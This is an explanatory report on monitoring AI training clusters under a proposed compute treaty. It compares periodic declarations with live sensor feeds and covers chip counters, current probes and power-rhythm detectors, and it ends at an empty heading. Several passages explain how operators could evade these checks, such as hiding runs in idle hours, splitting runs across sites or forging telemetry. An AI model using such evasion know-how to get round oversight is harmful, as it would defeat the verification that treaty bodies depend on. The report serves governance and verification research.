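# Live data feeds or periodic declarations: monitoring registered AI clusters under a training-compute treaty

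## Registered clusters, training limits and two ways to report

A training-compute treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would cap the computing that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. No such treaty is in force. In the usual design, each state tells an international organisation, the treaty body, where its large groups of AI chips are, and then keeps reporting what those chips do, through either periodic declarations or live feeds. A periodic declaration is a written account of chips and activities that a state submits at fixed intervals, such as every quarter or every year. A live feed is sensor data, or results that a device computes from sensor data, that reaches the treaty body continuously or within hours. The choice affects how soon the treaty body would learn of a forbidden training run and how much outsiders would learn about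 lawful work in the same building.

The running example is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The drafters work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft restricts research as well as capping compute. The drafters describe its numbers as best guesses, but it is still a useful example because article-by-article notes explain the reasons for each number.

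### What counts as a training run

Current AI models are large sets of numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the parameters.

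Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, to include pre-training (the first long pass over huge datasets), later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which adjusts the model using rewards for good outputs), and large searches over training settings if those searches update parameters. Finding a better prompt for an existing model does not count, because it changes no parameters.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures speed. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so a treaty also has to specify how operations on numbers of different lengths are counted. The draft uses the raw count or the equivalent count in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't make a run look smaller by switching formats.

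On that scale the draft draws three lines.

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report to the treaty body before the start, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that already existed when the agreement began | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The treaty bans heavy retraining of existing models because anyone can already download many large ones, and a treaty cannot recall those copies. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

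The highest training limit, 10^24 FLOP, is below what companies already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so compute has to stand in for capability. They also argue that the limit will loosen over time, because better algorithms have cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today. The drafters would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. The draft lets the treaty body's director-general change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless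 the US and China both agree to keep it.

### Why register clusters

A finished model is a file that is easy to copy and hide, and an inspector cannot tell from its size how many FLOP went into training it. The chips used for training are much harder to hide. A frontier training run needs thousands of them, and they are expensive and come through a narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty can therefore aim to monitor every large group of chips, leaving out only groups too slow to exceed the limit in any practical time.

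The draft treaty measures a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. States must register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The drafters calculate that a cluster of exactly 16 would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Few individuals own that much hardware.

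A registered cluster is a group of networked AI chips, above a size set by the treaty, whose location and contents a state has reported. The definition of a group matters because the obvious way to evade registration is to split a big cluster into small ones. Under the draft, chips belong to the same group if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to trigger registration.

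A lower threshold would cover more clusters but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They concede that their own threshold of 16 chips falls well inside the difficult range.

### How the draft mixes the two methods

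Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would move its clusters into declared facilities and send the treaty body a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, along with the connections between the chips. The state would then send an updated register at least every 90 days, as a periodic declaration.

Other duties are triggered by specific events. A state must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The treaty body must approve the transfer first, and inspectors may watch it. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction, so a state can't explain missing chips by saying they were scrapped. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government submits an estimate of the total FLOP and opens the training code and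 data to supervised review. Inspectors check that the run uses only approved techniques. During the run, the treaty body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause.

Under Article VII, states accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage". The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms inside the chips. Operators can also declare their workloads, and the treaty body can have some of them run again to check the declarations. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and someone must verify that they stay off.

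The division of labour makes sense because a workload can change in a minute, while the number of chips in a building changes slowly. The 14-day notice covers chip movements between one register and the next.

The draft calls for monitoring that is on-site as well as continuous, because Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology has security holes that would let a chip's owner get around it. They estimate that it needs two to five more years of development before anyone could rely on it. Until then, they want people and equipment in the building, or the power off. The draft therefore doesn't support relying on remote live feeds yet.

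### Recording, sending, receiving

"Continuous" can describe how often a device records, how soon the record leaves the building, or how constantly someone reads it. These are separate decisions. For example, a meter on a cluster's power supply might take a reading every second and store it in a sealed memory. If an inspector collects the memory once a quarter, the recording is continuous but the reporting is periodic. If the same meter sends its readings straight to the treaty body's headquarters, it provides a live feed.

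Recording too little and sending too late cause different problems. A gap in recording is permanent, because nobody can later reconstruct what the chips did in an hour that no sensor covered. A delay in sending loses no evidence, provided the stored readings are safe from tampering, but it lengthens detection time, the time from the start of a prohibited run to the moment the treaty body has evidence of it. A run that began the day after a quarterly collection could go on for almost 90 days before anyone looked at the readings. Sending data quickly does not make up for sparse recording, since one photograph a day misses nearly everything even if it is transmitted within a second.

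The state that hosts the cluster may find the identity of the receiver the hardest of the three to accept. Under Article X of the draft, the treaty body passes everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data, to the United States and China, and may not filter it. Readings sent to the treaty body from a Chinese data centre therefore reach the US government, and those from an American one reach the Chinese government. By contrast, inspectors of training runs above 10^22 FLOP may examine code and data on the premises but may not carry data or storage devices out. Scher and colleagues do say that the treaty body should see only what it needs, and no military secrets or user data. Since it may not filter what it passes on, the way to achieve this is to collect little, for instance by having an on-site device send a computed result instead of raw readings.

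The table sets the draft's provisions beside two arrangements that it neither requires nor rules out.

| Arrangement | When someone or something records | When the record goes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register (draft) | For each update | At least every 90 days | Treaty body, then the US and China |
| Transfer notice (draft) | For each planned move | At least 14 days before | Treaty body, then the US and China |
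| Training-run report (draft) | For each run above 10^22 FLOP | Before the run starts | Treaty body, with US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chip-use verification (draft) | Continuously | No interval set | Verifiers on site; anything the treaty body gets also goes to the US and China |
| Sealed recorder | Continuously | At each collection, such as quarterly | Whoever collects it |
| Live feed | Continuously | Within seconds to hours | Treaty body |

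Because of the gap in the fourth row, two governments could sign Article VII in good faith while expecting different kinds of monitoring. One might expect inspectors to open a cabinet of recordings on the premises, while the other expects data to be streamed to a foreign control room. The draft leaves the methods to the treaty body, subject to a veto by either the US or China.

Every row also assumes that the cluster is registered. A hidden cluster produces no declarations or sensor readings, so replacing quarterly reports with a live feed would not help find it. To find hidden clusters, the draft relies on satellites and other national intelligence, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A state must give access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection and can face at most 20 a year. But the call needs consensus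 on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues call secret projects on undeclared chips a significant challenge for their scheme.

### The politics in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington in September 2026, both sides announced a dialogue on AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two official texts side by side. Both say the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage limits training or requires countries to report chips. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to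 share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries still disagree over chips, which a treaty would have to count. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,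 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries objected.

In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, analysts at the Asia Society, an American policy institute, forecast a process of at least one to two years that ends in a looser set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. Their main reason is that neither country has one institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the result. An earlier channel, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

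Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement is missing, and they outline a hypothetical staged route toward it. The second stage would include secure communication channels between US and Chinese officials, of which the September incident channel is a modest version. It would also add yearly confidential disclosures of data-centre locations and capacities, and advance notice of very large training runs. The two countries would not set up and test ways of verifying what the chips are doing until the third stage. On this route, states would file declarations before any sensor went into a data centre.

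## What a periodic declaration contains and how it is checked

A declaration starts from records the cluster's operator already keeps. Scheduling software assigns chips to jobs and logs which chips each job used, when it started and stopped, and who ordered it. Companies that rent out computing also keep billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what these records already cover, including the type of chip, the chip-hours consumed (a chip-hour is one chip for one hour), the network layout and the power drawn.

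To turn the log into a declaration, the operator adds up the quarter's chip-hours, and someone labels each job as training, inference or something else. The labelling takes judgement. Reinforcement learning, for example, alternates between producing answers, which is inference, and adjusting parameters. Scher and colleagues' draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so an operator would probably label the whole job as training.

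The operator signs the totals and sends them to a national authority, such as a commerce ministry. The authority can demand company accounts, electricity records and sales invoices, so it is the first body able to test the operator's figures. It then files a return for all the country's clusters. Under the draft, the state must give the treaty body an accurate register, so it is responsible for an operator's false entry. Examiners at the treaty body can make comparisons that no single country can, such as checking whether the same serial number appears in two countries' lists.

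### A specimen for 10,000 H100-equivalents

No treaty text specifies what a periodic declaration must look like. The draft sets no format or interval for workload declarations, and its register covers only the chips and their connections. The invented example below combines a register with a workload declaration and adds a line for planned runs, an idea from a 2024 American proposal.

| Field | Entry |
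|---|---|
| Site and period | One building, with address; 1 January to 31 March (90 days) |
| Chips | 10,000 NVIDIA H100 in 1,250 servers of eight; serial numbers and network links in an annex |
| Chips added, moved or destroyed | None |
| Chip-hours available | 21,600,000 |
| Inference | 18,360,000 (85%) |
| Training | 216,000 (1%) |
| Other computing | 864,000 (4%) |
| Idle, repair and testing | 2,160,000 (10%) |
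| Run A (new model) | 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP; 1,000 chips for 150 hours |
| Run B (fine-tuning an older model) | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP; 500 chips for 40 hours |
| Runs below 10^22 FLOP | 31 runs; 46,000 chip-hours in total |
| Planned for next quarter | One run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, starting 12 May |
| Electricity bought | 20,500 megawatt-hours |
| Signature | Name of the responsible officer |

The FLOP figures are based on a rate of about 10^15 operations per second per chip. Scher and colleagues use the same rate, which is half the H100's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One chip-hour is therefore 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

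At that rate, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 278,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 per cent of the quarter's total. The whole cluster could finish it in 28 hours. The chip-hours listed in the specimen for idle time and repairs are enough to hide nearly eight such runs. The operator of a cluster this size therefore has to account for its time very precisely before a declaration can rule out a violation.

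### Two questions for the examiner

An examiner checks whether the declared facts are correct and whether anything is missing, as nuclear inspectors do with accounting reports. Correctness is easier to test because each line of the specimen declaration refers to something an inspector can go and see, such as a chip in its rack. Completeness is harder because an omitted item, such as a second hall full of chips or an unreported job run on declared chips, has no line to check.

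*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a manageable way to check completeness for declared chips. A cluster has only so many chip-hours in a quarter. If the operator keeps a registry of what the chips did, and verifiers confirm enough of the entries, the unexplained hours may be too few for a violation. In the specimen, verifiers would have to confirm 98.7 per cent of the hours to exclude a run of 10^24 FLOP. To exclude a banned retraining of an existing model, which takes only 10^23 FLOP, the unexplained hours would have to stay below 28,000 chip-hours, or 0.13 per cent of the total.

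This is harder with several clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may be able to spread one large run over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty clusters like the specimen would need to contribute only 14,000 chip-hours apiece, little enough to pass as a rounding error at any one site. The treaty body would have to add up the unexplained hours across all the sites. Compute accounting can't help with chips that a state never declared.

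### Checks from a desk

The easiest check uses only the declarations. In the specimen, 10,000 chips times 2,160 hours gives the stated total, and the four uses add up to it. Run A's FLOP divided by its chip-hours matches the expected speed of the chips. If the operator had listed 300,000 chip-hours for the same run, the examiner would ask why the chips ran at half speed, because the extra chip-hours could hide a second run. The examiner can also compare the runs with the reports that the draft requires before each one starts, and the chip count with the notices of transfers. These checks catch mistakes and careless lies, but a careful operator who trained a banned model for 28 hours would declare those hours as inference, and every total would still agree.

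An examiner can check a declaration against electricity bills, which come from outside the cluster. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the specimen's chips would use about 15,100 megawatt-hours in a quarter at full power, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A thousand undeclared chips running all quarter would add at least 1,500 megawatt-hours, about 7 per cent of the bill, and an examiner would want an explanation. A hidden run on declared chips would be much harder to detect. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the chips would use about 194 megawatt-hours. Even if servers and cooling doubled that, it would be less than 2 per cent of the bill, and the bill would barely change if the same chips would otherwise have been busy with inference.

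Economists have tested official statistics in the same way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites work that compared China's reported growth with its energy use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect energy figures to reveal only large violations, and note that a state could mask a data centre's consumption or put the centre inside a power plant. Scher and colleagues similarly rate electricity data as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but do not rate it as useful at 1,000 or below.

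Sales records can help check the declared list of chips. The draft calls for collecting several years of records from chip designers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and comparing the buyers with the declared clusters. Wasil and colleagues would add customs data and bank reports of large purchases. A region that imported far more chips than its declared clusters need would have to explain the excess. But buyers can get around these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 clusters the size of the specimen. Sales records also don't show what happened to a chip after it was sold.

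The value of these comparisons depends on who holds the other record. For a Chinese cluster of NVIDIA chips, an American company has the invoices. For a Chinese cluster of Huawei chips, the seller, the grid company and the national authority all answer to the government whose declaration is being checked. The same problem arises when an American cluster uses American suppliers. National checks work well for catching a company that deceives its own government, but they give foreigners little assurance about a government's secret project. Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors examine samples of the sales records, which helps only if the government can't tamper with the records first.

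### Checks on site

Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If the operator has secretly moved 5 per cent of the chips to another building, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, since the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. Scher and Thiergart point out that states could begin counting chips immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

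Interviews can reveal things that the operator never wrote down. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, data-centre staff, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors of AI developers conduct interviews and also review documents and transcripts of training runs. An employee who knows about a false entry may have no safe way to report it, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, where the employee doesn't have to initiate contact. The draft's whistleblower protections cover people who report falsified declarations and void non-disclosure agreements that would silence them.

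Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers at every cluster size, and interviews by foreigners as only somewhat useful. That seems right, since an employee whose government is cheating has good reason to keep quiet in a scheduled interview. Secrecy and small teams weaken both methods. A witness may also know that an unusual job ran one weekend but not how many FLOP it used.

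The most direct check is to inspect the logs used to calculate the totals. An inspector could choose a random chip and a random hour, ask which job was running, and then ask to see that job's invoice or code. About 230 random picks would give a 95 per cent chance of landing at least once on a hidden 10^24 FLOP run on the specimen cluster. Detecting a 10^23 FLOP run with the same probability would take about 2,300 picks.

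Sampling the run helps only if the inspector can recognise its log entry as false, and the operator wrote the log and could have rewritten it. Wasil and colleagues think that data-centre inspections would probably need chips that keep their own activity logs to detect unauthorised training. H100s contain counters for operations and data traffic, but Ansari regards them as weak evidence against a determined cheat because they were built for debugging and software can access them. Invoices are a useful second record when the customer is an independent company, but a firm or ministry that uses its own chips has no outside customer. Rerunning a sample of the declared jobs would be a stronger test than reading the records.

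### Reporting rules in the United States and Europe

Governments have tried to collect domestic declarations about AI computing, but none has used them to enforce a limit. In October 2023 President Biden directed the US Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to require reports from companies developing the most capable models and from anyone with a very large cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

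Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, the thresholds were 10^26 operations for a model, and 10^20 operations per second with links of at least 300 gigabits per second for a cluster. The specimen cluster has about a tenth of that computing speed, so its operator would not have had to report it. The model threshold is 100 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

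Cluster owners would have reported each cluster's location and total computing power. Developers would have reported their training activities, who held the finished model's parameters, how those were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. The Bureau, which had no limit to enforce, wanted this information to judge whether American industry could supply the military with capable and reliable AI.

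Parts of the procedure would still suit a treaty. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, allowed officials to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, and it protected companies' information as confidential. Companies would have had to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions, according to another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. Otherwise, a company could conceal a change by not reporting, without making a false statement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also asked for a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report. The institute is a think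 tank.

The Bureau never collected quarterly reports. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an AI policy database, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order the Bureau was acting on in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have lapsed with it.

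The European Union's notification rule has applied since August 2025 and is still in force. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The developer also has further obligations, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Unlike a quarterly declaration, the notification is triggered by crossing a threshold and concerns a model rather than a cluster. The owner of a data centre that only runs other companies' finished models has nothing to notify under this rule.

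Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None of them has set up an independent technical way to verify those figures or to detect runs that developers left out. He takes the US experience as evidence that compute reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody has tested its accuracy against a company trying to cheat. The domestic rules therefore support the claim that officials can collect declarations, but offer almost no evidence that officials can check them.

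### The case for and against declarations

The main argument for declarations is that states could start using them soon and at little cost. Operators already hold most of the data, and Ansari judges that providers could monitor through billing records today. Companies and governments also know how to handle returns. A declaration reveals relatively little. The specimen contains no code, training data or customer names, though a rival government would learn the size of the cluster and the date of its next large run.

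A signed declaration also gives inspectors stronger grounds to demand an explanation. If they find 500 chips that are not on the register a state signed, they have evidence of a false statement, whereas the same chips would be harder to interpret if the owner never had to declare anything. Under Article XI of the draft, a state must acknowledge such a concern within 36 hours and offer clarification within five days. If the executive council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, as they could an inspection, so proof that one of them had lied would mostly serve to justify the other's response.

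The first objection to periodic declarations is delay. The 28-hour run in the example could end almost three months before the operator had to file. This would matter less if false declarations were easy to spot, but a false one looks just like a true one until someone compares it with a record the operator doesn't control. Invoices, electricity bills and the racks themselves can provide that check for undeclared chips, but for a short banned run on declared chips, the examiner may have only the operator's own log and whatever the staff are willing to say. If the violation is discovered a year later, the operator will already have the finished model.

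## How sensors show what a cluster is doing

Sensors can give the examiner a record that the operator didn't write, whether they send a live feed or store their readings in a sealed recorder. A sensor measures a physical effect of the computation, such as the current a chip draws. If the treaty body owns the sensor, the operator can't change the reading by editing a file.

Researchers have proposed five main places to put sensors. Article VII of the MIRI draft mentions most of them without choosing between them.

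| Sensor | What it measures | How often | Who controls it | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | Power, temperature, clock speed, memory use, data traffic | About once a second | The operator, whose software reads them out | In everyday use, but with weak protection against forgery |
| Current probe on a chip's supply cable | Changes in current | Up to 10 million times a second | The treaty body, if it owns and seals the probe | Laboratory tests on a single chip |
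| Power meter for a rack or building | Total power | At least twice a second to detect training | The treaty body, if it owns and seals the meter | Meters exist, but detection of training is only simulated |
| Tap on the network | Data passing between servers or chips | Continuously, keeping a random sample | Shared, if both sides vet the device | Mostly at the design stage |
| Camera | Movement of people and equipment | Continuously or at short intervals | The treaty body, if it owns and seals the camera | Ordinary equipment |

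### Counters inside the chip

NVIDIA's chips constantly measure their own condition, and data centre operators can read the results through a standard software library. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of these measurements: how busy the processor is, how busy and how full the memory is, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going into and out of the chip. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and they contain no code, training data or model parameters. A more detailed profiling tool that another group used adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which rules it out for constant monitoring.

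Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, including cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. They split the readings into 30-second windows and used them to fit a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a window using simple tests, such as whether the average power is above a certain value.

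On runs the researchers had held back, the program correctly sorted 98.2 per cent of windows into training and everything else. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows. It also wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of permitted windows, about one in 33, which means many false alarms when thousands of chips report every half-minute. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

A treaty body would sometimes encounter chip models for which it had no example recordings. The researchers simulated this by training the program on eight chip models and testing it on the ninth, and accuracy was above 99 per cent every time. The test was probably easier than a real case, because many of the same jobs had also run on the other eight models.

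The main weakness is that the operator's software delivers the readings. A dishonest operator could send invented numbers or repeat an old recording, and a better sorting program would not help. Rahman and Tajdari say that against an operator who owns the chips, their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings. In a small part of the study, they compared the reported power of a desktop computer's chip with readings from a plug-in household meter, the kind of outside check a treaty body would need. A follow-up to an on-chip classifier of this kind is now planned with external sensors because readings can be forged, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research-funding site Manifund.

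Ansari rates this kind of classification as ready to use where operators cooperate, and as needing more engineering where they don't. He considers a different kind of counter, which would securely total the floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip performs, much further off. It would be the only sensor in this group to measure FLOP directly. In one proposed design, small security circuits spread across the chip deduct each computation from an allowance. In another, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all the instructions and data going to the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, a treaty body would have to infer training from its side effects.

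### A probe on the supply cable

An instrument outside the chip can take measurements without relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the cable that powers an NVIDIA H200, the successor to the H100. The coil picks up the current's magnetic field, so installing it doesn't require cutting the cable or altering the chip. It detects changes in the current but not its steady level. The researchers took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

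The researchers made 930 of these recordings. For 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they recorded inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The other 250 recordings covered 25 conditions unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. The researchers then fitted a random forest to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on language models left out of the fitting, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training".

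Training is recognisable because, after running examples through the model as inference does, the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then updates the parameters. This last phase, the optimizer update, stands out the most. The chip probably spends most of it moving numbers to and from memory, so its arithmetic units are less busy and the current dips.

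A slower probe than the one in the laboratory would be enough, because almost all the useful signal is in variations below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in every 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still about 95 per cent.

The 97 per cent comes from recordings of a single chip, so nobody knows how well the method would carry over to other chips. The inference recordings also covered only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers, which a commercial cluster does a great deal of. Rahman and Tajdari used a more varied mix of inference jobs, but their readings came from counters that the operator controls.

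Installing probes would also be a large job. At one probe per chip, the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the specimen declaration would need 10,000. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, expect that a regime aiming for small margins of error might need a sensor on every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would require far fewer but give less precise results.

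### The rhythm of training in a building's power

A single meter on the cable feeding a building would be much easier to install and guard. But it would measure the combined power of thousands of chips and everything else in the building, and the electrical equipment in between smooths out fast changes. The brief dips that identify training on one chip would therefore be hard to pick out. A slower pattern should still be visible because all the chips produce it at the same time.

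In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a different batch of examples and calculate changes to the model's parameters. They then combine their results so that they all continue from the same model. Each chip's power is high while it calculates and falls by around 30 per cent while it exchanges results. No chip can start the next round until the slowest has finished, so their power rises and falls together. A round usually takes between about two-thirds of a second and two seconds. If all 10,000 chips in the specimen cluster worked on one run, their combined power would drop by about 2 megawatts and recover roughly once a second.

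The total power used for inference can fluctuate a lot, but it has no such rhythm. A server answering users' requests adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing, and separate servers don't wait for each other.

The rhythm could therefore reveal a banned run that would barely show in the quarterly electricity bill.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this pulse and tested it on simulated power readings. Their main difficulty was that the pulse's frequency drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested link can slow a whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A standard test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs when the pulse was steady, but only 23 per cent when its frequency typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

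The new detector follows the beat as it moves, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then gives each frequency a contrast, which is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. Finally, it searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

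score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36

A real beat scores well because the path can follow it with few jumps. During inference, the strongest frequency changes at random, so a path that follows it loses points for every jump. The detector reports training if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1 per cent of simulated traces without a large training run exceed it.

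The simulated data centre had one main job taking 90 per cent of the AI computing power, plus four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background. The main job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half. The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, even at the largest drift, and all of them when the drift was 0.4 cycles a second or less. It also found every run when training's share of the power was only a fifth.

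The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, detection fell to about a third, because the readings were too far apart to trace the beat. Averaging over a full second had the same effect, because each average mixes the high-power and low-power phases. A meter that filters out fast changes before it takes a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second. These requirements are modest, but a treaty would have to specify them, because a meter that stores one-second averages would miss most runs.

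### What power readings leave open

The building-level result comes entirely from simulation. The simulated training is based on a model that other researchers developed to study the stability of electricity grids, using published measurements of data centres and chips. Nobody has been able to check that model numerically against a large facility, because the measurements needed are commercial secrets. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They found a beat on one real chip, an NVIDIA A100, but it was only a few watts out of about 370, because a single chip has no others to exchange results with. They plan to test the method on many chips with an external meter.

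The 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on the same simulation. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues now give one, but it will hold in a real building only if the permitted work there resembles their simulation of it. A treaty body would have to reset the threshold for each site, using recordings that it knew contained no prohibited training.

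Other loads also have regular cycles. Running a large batch of test questions through a finished model repeats the same steps, and a group of servers that only processes prompts, or a scientific program with a regular loop, can do the same. The A100's own power-control circuit produced an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, within the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known oscillations for each building, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. Making this list would require access to the building to study its equipment.

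A more basic problem is that permitted training has a beat too. Run A in the specimen declaration would have one, though it would be lawful under the MIRI draft if inspectors had approved it. The detector can't identify the run it has found or measure how many FLOP the run has used. Measuring the energy doesn't settle the FLOP count, because chips' rate of useful computation varies so much. Baker and colleagues put it at anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum, depending on the job and how well engineers have adapted it to the hardware. An alarm would therefore mean little until someone had compared it with the runs the operator had declared.

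Detection rates were also lower in all three studies when the researchers disguised the training, and fell below half in the hardest cases. This supports Scher and Thiergart's 2024 judgement that classifying work from power readings would probably be difficult against a determined state.

### Network taps and cameras

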